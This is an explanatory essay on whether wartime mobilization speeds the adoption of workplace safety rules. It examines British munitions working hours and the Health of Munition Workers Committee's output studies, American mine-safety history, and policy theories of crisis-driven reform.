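# Wartime mobilization as a trigger for adopting technology safety practices

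## What does it mean to say that war brings in safety rules?

Wartime mobilization is a state's redirection of industry, labor and law toward a war or a declared emergency. It changes how factories, mines and laboratories run and the rules that protect the people inside them. Pencavel (2014) reports in *The Productivity of Working Hours* that the British government suspended its limits on working hours in plants making war material in 1914, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. In September 1916, while the war continued, the Home Office issued an order that adopted a committee's advice to limit the week to 60 hours for women and an average of 65 to 67 hours for men.

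People who credit war with safety reform point to the second half of that story, arguing that an emergency can bring in, within months, a rule that reformers had sought for years. Others point to the first half, arguing that governments at war want output and drop whatever seems to slow it. Both can be true, since the same government did both to the same industry within about two years.

The optimistic claim has a longer history in research on the welfare state. Cooter (2004), in *Medicine's Militarization*, describes a "warfare is good for welfare" tradition that began with social reformers around the time of the First World War. Its best-known exponent was the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss, and the economic historian Alan Milward challenged the evidence for it. Welshman (1998), in *Evacuation and Social Policy During the Second World War*, reports that revisionist historians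 think Titmuss exaggerated how far wartime conditions laid a permanent basis for the welfare state. Obinger and Petersen (2017), in *Mass Warfare and the Welfare State*, still call the question contested, and they separate three phases in which a war might affect policy: the preparation, the fighting and the years afterward. This debate doesn't settle whether war brings in machine guards or gas tests, but that question raises the same difficulties, especially deciding what a war caused and how long a change has to last before it counts.

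### Safety and security

A safety practice is a standard, test, inspection or labor rule meant to prevent unintended harm from a technology or a workplace, whereas a security measure is a rule meant to stop deliberate harm by an enemy or a criminal.

A workplace can have strong security and still be unsafe. A laboratory might keep a dangerous virus behind a locked door, with guards, badges and a record of every vial. These measures would make theft difficult, but a technician could still catch the virus from a faulty ventilation cabinet. The locks might even make an accident worse if they slowed staff on their way out. Laboratory specialists use separate words for the two problems. The World Health Organization (2006) classes accidental infection as a biosafety risk, and puts unauthorized access, theft, misuse and intentional release under laboratory biosecurity.

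Wartime governments that fear spies and saboteurs issue many security rules, and counting all of them as safety rules would make the claim that war brings in safety rules true almost by definition. Before the First World War, the US Bureau of Mines, a federal research agency, followed a safety practice of testing explosives to find those with shorter, cooler flames, which were less likely to ignite gas in coal mines. During the war, the Bureau also had authority to regulate the production and use of explosives (Breslin 2010, *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research*). A rule made under that authority was a security measure if it kept dynamite away from saboteurs and a safety practice if it prevented accidental explosions in storage. A single storage rule could well have done both. Whether a rule counts as a safety practice depends on the harm it addressed, whichever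 agency issued it.

### Five questions to put to each case

Stories about war and reform are easy to tell and hard to check. Five questions make the checking more even from one case to the next:

1. Did people know of the hazard, and had someone proposed the remedy, before the war?
2. Had peacetime efforts to get the remedy adopted failed?
3. Did a wartime body, or a power that the government held because of the war, impose the rule?
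4. Did anyone enforce it?
5. Did it last after the war?

Prior knowledge matters because wars create hazards of their own. In Mètode's *Interview with Leo van Bergen*, the historian of military medicine gives the example of gas gangrene, a wound infection he attributes entirely to trench warfare. A doctor who joined a civilian hospital in November 1918 had no use there for expertise in gas gangrene. A rule that addresses only a hazard created by the war may be a good rule, but it is poor evidence that mobilization can revive a stalled reform.

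To say that war brought in a safety rule, we also need to check that peacetime would have failed to produce it, since legislatures at peace have sometimes moved fast. MacLaury's *The job safety law of 1970* describes "phossy jaw", a disfiguring and sometimes fatal disease of the jawbone among workers who made white phosphorus matches. The federal Bureau of Labor published a study of it in 1910. By 1912 Congress had put a prohibitive tax on the matches, and the Diamond Match Company had agreed to release its patented substitute for general use. If a war had broken out in 1911, it would have been a mistake to credit it with these changes.

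Requiring that a safety rule come from a wartime body or power excludes rules that merely coincided with a war. The United States was fighting in Vietnam when President Nixon signed a far-reaching coal mine safety law in December 1969, and also a year later when he signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which gave the federal government authority over job safety for most of the country's workers. Neither law came out of a wartime agency or rested on a wartime power. If anything, the war delayed the second law. MacLaury lists antiwar demonstrations among the events that drew attention away from an earlier version of the bill, which died in 1968 without a vote.

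Enforcement is a separate question because a wartime safety rule can have as little effect as many American safety laws had before the world wars. By 1890, 22 states had provided for mine safety inspectors and 14 had factory inspectors. According to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a chapter from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the states rarely enforced these early laws, partly because the inspectors, often political appointees, had too little training to recognize even obvious hazards. MacLaury adds that some inspectors had no legal right to enter a workplace.

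Safety measures adopted in wartime may not outlast the war. When the United States entered the First World War, Congress set up a Working Conditions Service, which inspected war production sites and advised companies on reducing hazards. The government let it expire when the war ended, though the Labor Department kept its records in the hope that public support would return. Scholars of emergency government describe a ratchet effect, in which powers gained in a crisis shrink afterward but not to their old level. The service does not fit this pattern because it ended entirely.

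Few cases will get a yes on all five questions, and some questions matter more than others. Enforcement matters more than permanence, because a rule that officials enforced only until the armistice still protected people during the war, while a rule that nobody enforced protected no one, however long it lasted.

### Disaster as the rival trigger

Even if the answer to all five questions is yes, a disaster could have caused the rule instead of the war. Many safety laws followed a peacetime catastrophe, and the clearest example is American coal mining.

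On December 6, 1907, explosions wrecked two connected coal mines at Monongah, West Virginia, and killed 362 men and boys. It remains the worst mine disaster in American history. (*Monongah Mine Disaster*, an entry in e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia, gives the toll as at least 361 and says that investigators never definitively established the cause.) Five days before Monongah, an explosion had killed 34 miners at the Naomi mine in Pennsylvania, and on December 19 another killed 239 at the Darr mine, also in Pennsylvania. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) counts 18 coal mine disasters in 1907, defining a disaster as an accident with five or more deaths.

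Congress responded in steps between 1908 and 1910, when no American mobilization was under way. In May 1908 it authorized research into the causes of mine explosions, and in 1909 government scientists published their first list of explosives that miners could safely use in coal. That November a fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259 more people. On May 16, 1910, Congress approved the act that created the Bureau of Mines. Breslin, MacLaury and MSHA's online exhibition *Mining Disasters* all treat Monongah as a main reason the Bureau was created.

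For Monongah, the answers to the same five questions are mixed. It was well known that coal mines exploded, but the science was unfinished, and the Bureau was still staging tests in 1911 to show that coal dust could explode with no methane in the air. Peacetime efforts had certainly failed, since a Nevada senator had introduced the first bill for a federal mining bureau in 1865. No wartime power played any part. The Bureau lasted until 1996, but it lacked force because it could not enter a mine without permission. MSHA dates the Bureau's first inspection authority to 1941.

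Bureau of Mines staff wrote in *Some Outstanding Safety Records in the Mining and Allied Industries* that the agency had never had legal authority to enforce anything "except during war years", when it received whatever enforcement power was "necessary to the national security". So the disaster produced a lasting agency without enforcement power, and war temporarily gave it some. It is unclear whether this did much for miners' safety, because "necessary to the national security" could as easily describe a security measure or a drive for more coal.

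Disasters also draw attention to some dangers more than others. Explosions made the headlines, and five of the nine headings in the Bureau's summary of its first five years of work concerned explosions, explosives, lamps, electrical equipment and rescue. Falls of roof and pillar coal killed miners more steadily, 23,260 of them in the United States between 1870 and 1913. Even in 1907, the worst year for explosions, falls killed more miners per thousand than gas and dust did. War, in turn, draws attention to whatever affects fighting strength. Van Bergen says that surgery and psychiatry gained standing in the First World War because surgeons and psychiatrists could show that their work was useful to the army, while gynecology and the care of children declined for lack of money.

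War and disaster are sometimes impossible to separate as triggers, because a mobilized industry has disasters of its own. Pencavel mentions huge explosions at British munitions factories at Faversham in 1916, Silvertown in 1917 and Chilwell in 1918. Someone who found a new rule on handling explosives soon after one of these could credit either the war or the blast. It makes sense then to look at who imposed the rule and what argument they gave for it, and to accept that the answer may be both.

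### Selection and timing

The evidence has two further problems, and both of them flatter the optimistic claim.

One problem is selection bias. A successful wartime reform leaves behind a committee, a set of reports and often an agency whose historians write about its origins. The committee that advised on British munitions hours, for example, produced 21 memoranda. A lapse leaves much less evidence, since skipped inspections produce no reports. Anyone who starts from famous safety rules and traces their origins will therefore find wars but miss the rules that were suspended during them.

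Van Bergen makes this complaint about his own field. Asked whether war advances medicine, he "most fiercely" disagreed, because fundamental progress needs the consultation across borders, repeatable experiments and long aftercare that peace offers. He contrasts two Dutch doctors. One went to a German hospital in 1914, hurried home within a year from what he considered butchery, and by 1925 was announcing how much the war had taught. The other served at the front throughout and said that doctors had learned only how to do faster what they already knew. Van Bergen says that believers in the benefits of war ignored the second doctor and cited only evidence that supported their view. This is one historian's judgment, given in an interview without a count of cases, but it suggests that researchers should look for failures in the same wars and industries as the successes.

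The other problem is timing. A reform already on its way may arrive during a war and seem to have been caused by it. Accounts of disasters have the same problem. In 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, less than five miles from Monongah, killed 78 men, and the uproar led to the coal mine law of 1969. But the Johnson administration had already sent Congress a stronger mine safety bill that fall, so the explosion added support for a reform that was already under way.

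Long trends also mislead anyone who judges a rule by what followed it. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 13.47 per million tons produced in 1870 to 4.78 by 1914, so almost any law passed between those dates would seem to have worked if judged by the death rate.

The same objection applies to British munitions hours. *Industrial Fatigue and the Productive Body* (Blayney, 2017) shows that research on tired workers was well under way before 1914. The Home Office had hired a physiologist in 1912 to find a test for fatigue in factories, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science had set up committees on the subject in 1908 and 1913. *Industrial Welfare and Labour Regulation in Britain* describes wartime welfare policy as in some respects "state endorsement of methods used by employers" before the war.

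Yet Blayney also finds that this research had hardly touched the way British industry organized its work by 1914, and that a scandal over the shortage of artillery shells in 1915 made it urgent government business. The war gave an existing idea a new push, which is close to what the Dutch doctor at the front said about medicine. The form of the claim most worth testing is that mobilization can speed the adoption of a remedy people already have. Testing it requires an estimate of how long adoption would have taken without the war, and for most cases that estimate will be rough.

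## Why might an emergency achieve what lobbying could not?

War can speed up the adoption of a known remedy only by changing whatever held it back. One common obstacle in peacetime is that safety rules often protect people other than those who pay for them. An employer, for example, buys the machine guard that protects a worker's fingers. Another is that a bill has to get through a committee, a full legislature and often a court, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

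Mobilization usually changes several of these conditions at once. Each change gives reformers an opening, but it can also give officials a reason or an easy way to relax safety rules.

| What war changes | How this can bring a safety rule in | How it can weaken safety |
|---|---|---|
| The state becomes the main buyer | Officials write safety conditions into contracts | Officials need the supplier too much to insist, or shield it from lawsuits |
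| Output becomes urgent | Injury and fatigue now cost the state shells and ships | Short deadlines rule out anything that stops the line |
| The executive gains emergency powers | It can act without a new law | It can suspend rules and inspections just as fast |
| Opposition looks unpatriotic | Employers hesitate to fight a rule | Workers hesitate to complain |
| Workers become scarce | They can bargain for better conditions | The government bars or breaks strikes |
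| The state pays for research | Tests settle disputed facts | Secrecy keeps the facts from workers and inspectors |

### The state as customer

*American Workers' Experience with Socialism During the World Wars* (Pencavel, 2025) describes the American state in both wars as a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that sellers depend on it. This gives officials a way around the legislature, because a purchasing department can often write contract conditions itself, without the majority vote needed for a law that binds every employer. The conditions bind only firms that sell to the government, but a firm that refuses them may find no other customer for its shells.

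The government can also remove the firm's main objection, which is cost. Many war contracts were "cost-plus", meaning that the government paid the firm's expenses plus a profit. When the National War Labor Board, which settled American labor disputes in 1918 and 1919, raised wages, employers were assured that these contracts would cover the increase. A cost-plus contract could pay for a ventilation fan in the same way.

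The threat of losing a contract changed some firms' behavior, although the clearest example concerns hiring. During the Second World War, according to the magazine The American Prospect, the head of the Vultee aircraft company announced that it would not employ Black workers, and executives of North American Aviation said the same about a new plant in Kansas. The government told both companies to change their policies or lose their contracts, and both plants began to hire Black workers.

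The government has less leverage over its suppliers when it has nowhere else to buy. The 100 largest companies held 70 percent of American military contracts, and officials could not easily have replaced them. The War Production Board, which allocated the contracts, once ordered the War Department to give Chrysler $10 million of work even though Ford, which had violated labor law, had bid less. But as demand for output grew, the board too often ignored such violations.

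A government that wants to keep its suppliers may also offer them legal immunity. Suppose a firm hesitates to make a new explosive, because one accident could bankrupt it, until the government promises to protect it from lawsuits. An accident now costs the firm less, so it has less reason to spend money on preventing one, and injured workers lose a way to make the firm disclose what happened. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 American law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, includes this kind of protection for companies that obey orders issued under it. Immunity need not make a plant more dangerous if the government compensates the injured itself and polices the plant to limit what it pays, but that requires inspectors.

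### Output and payback time

When many people are looking for work, an employer can replace an injured worker the next day, and the worker's family bears most of the loss. Conscription and war orders create a labor shortage. In the figures Pencavel uses, the number of unemployed Americans fell from 9.48 million in 1939 to 0.67 million in 1944. When no trained replacement is available, every injury and exhausted shift reduces the army's supplies, and reformers can present safety to officials as a way to produce more shells.

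Military concerns had strengthened such arguments before, even in peacetime. In 1828 a Prussian general, Heinrich Wilhelm von Horn, complained to his king that child labor in textile mills was reducing the number of soldiers from the Rhineland. His report helped bring about Germany's first labor protection law, which banned the employment of children under nine. But there was no urgent war, and the law took eleven years to pass.

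The output argument also holds only if the safety measure makes up soon enough for the production lost during its installation. In a hypothetical factory, fitting a guard to a machine stops the production line for five days. The guard then prevents accidents that would have lost the factory one day of production a month, so the factory makes up its loss after five months. A government that expects a decisive battle in three months would refuse the guard, because the factory would still be two days of output behind. A government planning for two years of war would accept it, because the factory would gain 24 days of production and lose five.

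To find how many months the guard takes to make up for the days lost in fitting it, divide those days by the days it saves each month. The guard saves time overall if the war lasts longer than that. A shortage of workers shortens the period. If injured workers are so hard to replace that accidents waste two days a month instead of one, the guard makes up for the lost days in two and a half months, and even the government with a battle in three months should want it.

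Few governments know how long a war will last. Suppose officials see a 90 percent chance that it will end in three months and a 10 percent chance that it will last two years. Accepting the guard still leaves them very slightly ahead on average, because a 10 percent chance of gaining 19 days outweighs a 90 percent chance of losing two. Refusing it to protect output therefore makes sense only if officials are almost certain the war will be short, or believe that a shell today is worth several next year. Officials who fear defeat next month do believe that, and they may be right. In formal models of technology races, similar deadline pressure leads rivals to give up safety to finish first.

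Britain changed its policy on munitions workers' hours between 1914 and 1916. It may have done so because the government had come to expect a longer war, though other things had also changed by then.

If a wartime government adopts safety measures only to protect output, it will probably act on hazards that cause harm quickly and neglect slower ones. Explosions, acute poisoning and fatigue reduce production within days or weeks. Silica dust usually takes ten years or more to scar a miner's lungs, so controlling it may never raise output enough during a war to justify the measure on those grounds, however many lives it saves.

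### Emergency powers and public mood

Emergency powers reduce the number of people who have to agree to a change. In 1917 the US Supreme Court upheld agreements in which workers promised, as a condition of employment, not to join a union. The National War Labor Board still ruled against the gun maker Smith & Wesson for using them. It reasoned that leading employers had waived their legal rights when they accepted the board's principles, just as union leaders had given up the right to strike. Smith & Wesson refused to comply, and President Wilson had the War Department seize the plant. He acted under a 1916 law that let the president seize plants in wartime. Congress had not voted on the agreements, and the court had not reversed itself. The board limited its ruling to "the period of the war", which left open whether such gains would last. The economic historian Robert Higgs studied this problem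 as the ratchet effect.

The same powers can remove protection, usually more easily than they can create it. Creating a safety rule requires drafting a standard, hiring inspectors and explaining the rule to factories, but a minister can suspend an existing rule by signing an order, as the British government did with its limits on working hours in 1914. Inspection can also lapse without an order when the army conscripts some inspectors and the ministry moves others to more urgent work. The rule then still exists, but nobody checks whether factories follow it.

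The political scientist John Kingdon considered why a crisis sometimes helps reformers in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that get attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a policy can get onto the agenda when the streams meet during a brief "policy window". A crisis or an accident may open the window, and so may "policy entrepreneurs", people who push a proposal persistently and watch for the right moment.

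Kingdon's theory supports two of the mechanisms, the shift in public mood and the faster decisions that emergency powers allow. It also explains why a remedy that already exists has an advantage. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues write that one condition for success is that advocates have a solution available before they draw attention to the problem. They also point out that a crisis leaves less time for decisions, so officials have less chance to invent a remedy.

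Kingdon's theory doesn't predict the direction of change. In one of the cases that Petridou and colleagues cite, reformers used the closer coordination of health agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic to start new treatment services for patients with drug addiction. In another, President George W. Bush and Vice President Cheney used the political climate after the September 11 attacks to argue for the invasion of Iraq. An employers' association could use an emergency to seek the repeal of rules it has long opposed, as readily as a reformer could use one to propose a new standard.

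The public mood in wartime can restrain opponents of safety rules. In peacetime an employer can attack a limit on working hours as meddling. Once the government has said that the limit will get more shells to the front, an employer who attacks it appears to put profit above soldiers' lives, and may keep quiet.

This pressure is hard to measure because employers who kept quiet left little record. It also had clear limits. Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, defied the labor board of the Second World War until soldiers removed him from his office. Patriotism could also silence complaints from workers. The American Prospect describes how committees of workers and managers, which began with housing, health and safety among their concerns, soon spent most of their effort on speeding up production, which the magazine calls "a kind of patriotic sweating".

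### Scarce workers and banned strikes

Military orders raise the demand for labor just as conscription cuts the supply. Workers who dislike the conditions in one plant can move to another, and a strike deprives the government of output it can't get elsewhere, so employers and officials have a reason to offer more. In the Second World War, Pencavel reports, a new National War Labor Board limited wage increases but didn't count reasonable insurance and pension benefits toward the limit. Some firms therefore competed for workers by offering health insurance, pensions and paid vacations. Of these, only the vacations could have made anyone safer on the job. The example shows that workers can use their bargaining power to gain benefits other than pay, though they may not choose to use it for safety.

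The sociologist Stanislav Andreski stated the idea of wartime bargaining in very general terms in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His "military participation ratio" is the proportion of a population that a state uses for military purposes. He argued that social inequality tends to shrink as this ratio rises, because rulers who depend on many people have to give them something in return. *Review of Herbert Obinger, Klaus Petersen and Peter Starke, eds* (2019) notes that Titmuss "drew heavily" on Andreski's book for a 1958 essay, "War and Social Policy".

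Titmuss made a related argument about Britain in his 1950 official history of wartime social policy. In its chapter *Unfinished business*, he wrote that the government, which had once helped only the poor, had by the end of the war accepted a duty to ward off distress among almost all classes. He thought this had much to do with shared danger. Bombs fell on rich and poor alike, so the government offered help to everyone. In a passage that the historian Jessica Meyer quotes, Titmuss also argued that the mobilization of "virtually the effort of all citizens" led to demands for social justice after the war.

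Titmuss and Andreski support labor scarcity better than shared danger as an explanation of why war might improve workplace safety. A government that needs people's work has to offer them better terms. Shared danger applies less well to factories because bankers face air raids along with lathe operators, but only the operators risk injury from the lathes.

Even that mechanism doesn't help everyone equally. The political sociologist Yagil Levy argues that groups differ in how well they can convert the power they gain from military service into civilian rights, and treats the participation ratio as one of five variables that affect this. The kind of mobilization matters too. Peltier (2025), in *The Relationship between Military Spending & Inequality*, reviews economic studies and finds that most of the evidence links higher military spending to greater inequality. The studies that find the opposite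 tend to examine spending that employs many lower-skilled workers. The review covers income, and mostly ordinary military budgets, so it is indirect evidence about safety in a world war. Still, it suggests that workers gain less bargaining power when a state buys expensive machines than when it needs a lot of labor.

Governments can also compel workers instead of bargaining with them. Andreski expected the growth of armed forces to make societies more hierarchical and concentrate power in a single authority, according to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005). The strike bans fit that part of his theory. Workers who stop work over a dangerous machine are enforcing a safety rule themselves, and when there are few inspectors, they may be the only ones enforcing it. If the government forbids the strike, an employer can ignore the complaint with little consequence.

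North American Aviation was one of the companies that the American government had pressed to hire Black workers. In 1941, before the United States entered the war, the company's workers in California went on strike over grueling hours. The government seized the plant, and more than 2,500 troops with fixed bayonets broke up the picket lines. The local draft board took away some strikers' exemptions from military service, and the strike soon ended.

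Once the country was at war, union leaders pledged not to strike. In return, the labor board adopted a policy that brought most new war workers into unions almost automatically, and it required employers to set up grievance procedures. These procedures could do some of what strikes had done for safety, if managers acted on the complaints. Many workers evidently thought the exchange was not enough, because more strikes began in 1944 than in any earlier year.

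### Research and secrecy

Some safety reforms stall because employers deny that a dust or a long shift does harm, and reformers have neither the money nor the factory access to prove it. A government at war may need the answer for its own purposes. It can pay for the study and give researchers access to the plants that supply it, and reformers can then use the results too.

Penicillin is the usual example of war speeding up research. Scientists discovered it in the 1920s and showed its power in patients early in the Second World War, and manufacturers were making it in large quantities by the war's end. The historian David Edgerton accepts this example but doubts the general claim. In Imperial College London's *Technologies of War and Peace*, he cites Sir Henry Tizard, a leading scientific adviser to the British government, who said in 1948, "It is a mistake to suppose that science advances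 rapidly in a war." Tizard thought a few branches gained while knowledge as a whole advanced more slowly. Edgerton concludes that war has probably held back the main civil technologies, though he concedes that "we cannot really be certain".

Edgerton's doubts count more against the idea that war produces new knowledge about hazards than against the idea that it spreads existing knowledge. One of his own examples supports the second idea. The physicist Patrick Blackett complained during the war that too little effort was going into "the proper use of what we have got", and wanted scientists to spend less time on new weapons and more on using existing equipment better. Someone with a proven but neglected safety device could have made much the same case.

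Edgerton also challenges the tradition that Titmuss represents. In Times Higher Education's *To the victors, the spoils?* (1995), he argued that the main effect of the Second World War on Britain was to create a "warfare state". Britain spent more on social security than on defense in the early 1930s, but more on defense after the war. Logos' *Warfare State*, a review of Edgerton's book of that name, reports his finding that welfare spending did not regain its 1932 level relative to military spending until 1970. Budgets are a poor guide to safety rules, however, because a rule about machine guards costs the treasury very little. Edgerton's observation that a vast part of the postwar British state worked in secret, away from Parliament, is more relevant here.

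Secrecy harms safety. Workers who don't know what they are handling can't ask for protection from it. A doctor who notices the same illness in a dozen of them may not be free to publish, and an inspector without clearance may not be allowed in. Secrecy also keeps disasters, the other major trigger of reform, from having that effect. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden harm that can move an issue up the political agenda, and his definition requires that the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. If censors keep an explosion out of the newspapers, the public can't press the legislature to prevent the next one, even if many people died.

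## How did war change working hours and factory health in Britain?

British employers had evidence for a shorter working week two decades before the war. In 1893 William Mather cut the week at the Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48, and output did not fall in proportion. The government then shortened hours at some of its own works, including the Woolwich Arsenal, and Mather's trial inspired the Zeiss optical works in Germany to cut its working day from nine hours to eight. Pencavel reports that most private employers in Britain found reasons to doubt the result, and that the 48-hour week did not become normal there for another 25 years. The economist John Hicks later suggested that it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could cut hours and maintain output. Mather may also have presented the idea in terms that did not appeal to them. Blayney finds that his account stressed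 the moral effect of shorter hours as much as the physical one, cited no science, and never used the words "fatigue" or "efficiency".

Working hours rose after August 1914. Weeks of more than 90 hours were not uncommon, and some men worked more than 100. Hours had probably fallen a little by early 1916. But in a sample of more than 3,000 men from eight arms plants, over a third of those aged 41 or older worked between 70 and 100 hours a week, according to figures that Pencavel cites. Among boys of 18 and under, 58 percent worked more than 60 hours.

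Before the war, British factory law limited working hours only for women and workers under 18, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917), which reprints many of the British documents. The normal limit for women was 60 hours a week. Men relied on custom and union agreements, one of which capped overtime in engineering at 32 hours a month. The war weakened both kinds of protection. The government let factories exceed the legal hours and employ women at night, although Britain had agreed to prohibit women's night work under an international convention. In March 1915, union leaders meeting at the Treasury agreed to suspend, until the end of the war, any rule or custom that restricted production.

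The Munitions of War Act of July 1915 turned that bargain into law. It banned strikes and lockouts in the munitions industry, and a worker could not move to another munitions employer without a "leaving certificate" from the last one. Employers could still dismiss workers. A lathe operator who objected to an 80-hour week could not strike or easily move to a job with shorter hours. The government dropped the certificates in October 1917. But the Act also let the Minister of Munitions take control of private factories and demand details of their hours and working conditions, which made a large study of fatigue possible.

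### A committee appointed to raise output

In September 1915 David Lloyd George, the first Minister of Munitions, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee. Its chairman, Sir George Newman, was a government medical officer, and its members included physiologists, factory inspectors, an engineering employer and a Labour MP. A ministry official reminded one member that the Committee's purpose was "securing an improved output of munitions of war". The Committee accepted this and would not object in principle to any number of working hours if workers stayed healthy and efficient.

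The Hospital's *Hospital and Institutional News* (1915) commented on October 2 that people had long urged such an inquiry, and that without the war "we should have had to wait much longer". This is only one journal's opinion, and official research on fatigue had begun before the war, although no minister was waiting for its results.

The Committee's first memorandum, in November 1915, attacked Sunday work. Some factories changed their crews from day to night shifts by having them work 18 hours without a break. Many employers told the Committee that seven days' labor produced only six days' output, though few had figures. One firm with figures had cut the nominal week in a heavy machine shop from 78½ hours to 65½ by giving men more time off at weekends. Over the next three months the men actually worked slightly more, 60 hours a week instead of 59½, because they missed fewer shifts.

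The Committee wrote that employers had started making munitions "by sprinting as if for a short race", when the course would be a long one. It argued that the war would last long enough for shorter hours to be worthwhile. Managers who agreed had done nothing, it explained, because competition made it hard for one firm to cut hours alone, so the government might have to restrict hours at every factory under its control.

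The Committee's advice on weekly hours followed in January 1916. Employers disagreed completely. Some strongly favoured a 48-hour week, while others worked their men 15 hours a day and insisted that any less would reduce output. The Committee knew of no employer who had adopted shorter hours and wanted to go back. It had not yet found any serious breakdown among workers, but it justified its limits by the strain it expected if the war went on. It proposed that men average no more than 65 to 67 hours a week, and that continuous work above 60 hours a week end for women as soon as practicable. Boys could work as long as men, though factories should try to keep those under 16 to 60 hours.

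The Committee was asking the government to return to the peacetime limit for women, but for men it accepted a week about 12 hours longer than the one Mather had thought too long in 1893. The advice would have been a great relief to anyone working 80 hours, but it would have only partly reversed the wartime increase in hours.

The Home Office did not issue its General Order until September 1916. In the meantime, the army was preparing for the Battle of the Somme, which began on July 1. The historian Angela Woollacott, whom Pencavel cites, describes a labor paper's complaint that the Ministry had let two factories move from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts despite union protests. The Ministry had appointed the Committee, but it apparently stopped following the Committee's advice when a big offensive was close.

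How well officials enforced the order is harder to establish. McIvor (1987), in *Manual Work, Technology, and Industrial Health, 1918-39*, writes that the government made shorter hours and the abolition of Sunday work part of its management of wartime labor. Blayney notes that historians still disagree about how far the Committee changed hours in practice. The effect on men's hours is the most doubtful. An earlier Home Office order had directly bound only women and young people, and it affected men because their work depended on those workers being present.

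### Vernon's factory counts

The Committee's best evidence came from Horace Vernon, an Oxford physiologist who had spent part of a university vacation working in a Birmingham munitions factory. In August 1916 he reported on several groups of workers whose factory had shortened its hours early that year. Most made fuses, the devices that set off shells. They were paid by the piece, so the factory already recorded what each person produced.

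For each group, Vernon set average hourly output before Christmas 1915 at 100, then multiplied hourly output by the hours actually worked to get weekly output. The 100 women who turned fuse bodies on lathes worked 68.2 hours a week before Christmas, which gives 6,820. By the spring they were working 59.7 hours a week at an hourly rate of 123, which gives 7,343, or 8 percent more output in 8.5 fewer hours.

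| Group | Hours worked per week, before and after | Change in hourly output | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women turning fuse bodies | 68.2, then 59.7 | +23% | +8% |
| 27 men cutting screw threads by hand | 61.5, then 55.4 | +22% | +10% |
| 9 youths doing similar hand work | 68.3, then 57.0 | +42% | +19% |
| 21 women minding thread-cutting machines | 67.4, then 59.3 | +9% | −4% |
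| 17 youths minding boring machines | 75.6, then 59.4 | +8% | −15% |

Shorter hours raised output in jobs that used muscle or constant attention. The machine minders stood idle for most of each cycle, so the machine set the pace and fewer hours meant fewer parts. Vernon concluded that output in heavy work peaked at 56 hours a week or less, and that very light work might need 70 or more. He criticized managers for imposing the same hours on everyone.

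He also checked other explanations. The machines and materials for turning fuse bodies had not changed, and the women with months of experience produced almost exactly as much per hour as the newer ones. The previous summer, by chance, 17 of the women had worked shorter weeks than 14 others. By the end of that period the 17 were producing 18 percent more per hour, and the difference vanished when both groups went back to the same hours.

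The benefit of shorter hours took time to appear. In the first fortnight after the January cut, hourly output barely moved and the women's weekly total fell below its level before Christmas. A manager who judged the change at that point would have reversed it. Once output improved, one week's gain made up for that fortnight's loss, although a shortage of materials in February makes it unclear exactly when the improvement began. The delay also weakens Vernon's main counterexample, 23 men whose hourly output hardly fell when their hours rose from 48 to 60, because he could follow them for only three weeks.

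Vernon's most serious reservation was that the figures described "the fittest who were strong enough to survive", since workers who could not stand the pace had left. He therefore said that the best hours for peacetime would be considerably shorter than his maximums. He thought the number who had left was almost impossible to discover, but Major Greenwood, a medical statistician who had worked for the Committee, later gave some idea of it. According to *Health in War Industries* (1919), a report of a talk by Greenwood, very few factories employing women still had more than 80 percent of their recruits after three months, and some had only 65 to 70 percent.

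### Pencavel's curve

Almost a century later, Pencavel fitted a curve to Vernon's weekly records. Each of the 122 observations gave one group's average hours and output for one week. The groups were women turning fuse bodies (56 observations), women cutting screw threads by machine (26), men cutting threads by hand (31) and youths boring caps (9). Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Pencavel let each group have its own level of output, because the jobs differed, but assumed that extra hours affected every group in the same way.

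Below 49 hours the relationship is a straight line. Output was proportional to hours, so a week 10 percent longer produced about 10 percent more. From 49 hours upward the line bends:

output = output at 49 hours + 126 × (hours − 49) − 4.5 × (hours − 49)²

Output is measured in points on Vernon's index, on which a typical week scored a little over 6,000. Because the squared term is negative, each extra hour adds less than the one before. One more hour adds about 126 points at 49 hours, about half that at 56 hours, and nothing at 63 hours. Beyond 63 hours, total output falls. The curve is symmetric around this peak, so a 70-hour week produces almost exactly as much as a 56-hour week.

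Long weeks usually included Sunday, so some of the lost output that the curve shows at long hours may have come from missing a day of rest. When Pencavel separated the two effects, working without a rest day reduced output by about 10 percent at the same weekly hours, and the peak of the curve moved from 63 hours to 68.

Pencavel's estimates do not support his calculation that a 48-hour week with Sunday free would produce 1.4 percent more than a 70-hour week worked over seven days. He gets that figure by subtracting the Sunday loss from his first curve, which already includes some of that loss. His second equation, which allows for Sunday work, gives the 70-hour week roughly a tenth more output than the 48-hour week, for almost 50 percent more hours. It still gives the 70-hour week slightly less output than a 56-hour week with Sunday free. The evidence therefore supports the Committee's case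 against the longest weeks better than it supports the claim that a 48-hour week would not reduce output.

Only a few weeks of data lie beyond the curve's peak, and Pencavel prefers the cautious conclusion that above 60 hours output did not respond much to hours at all. Hours were also not assigned at random. They varied with military demand, holidays, sickness and shortages of material, any of which could have affected output independently. Patriotism may have kept people working through fatigue that would have slowed them in peacetime, and the records left out the sick, so the curve may understate the harm of long hours. The war did make the figures more reliable in one respect. Before 1914 many pieceworkers had held back for fear that employers would cut their rates, and the Munitions of War Act banned that practice.

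The relationship between hours and output also varied with the job. Another of the Committee's investigators, Ethel Osborne, recorded the output of 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, some of which weighed about 140 pounds. Their weekly output rose in a nearly straight line between 25 and 63 hours of work. Osborne's hourly counts showed that production rose for the first four to six hours of a shift and then declined, but the last hours still added shells.

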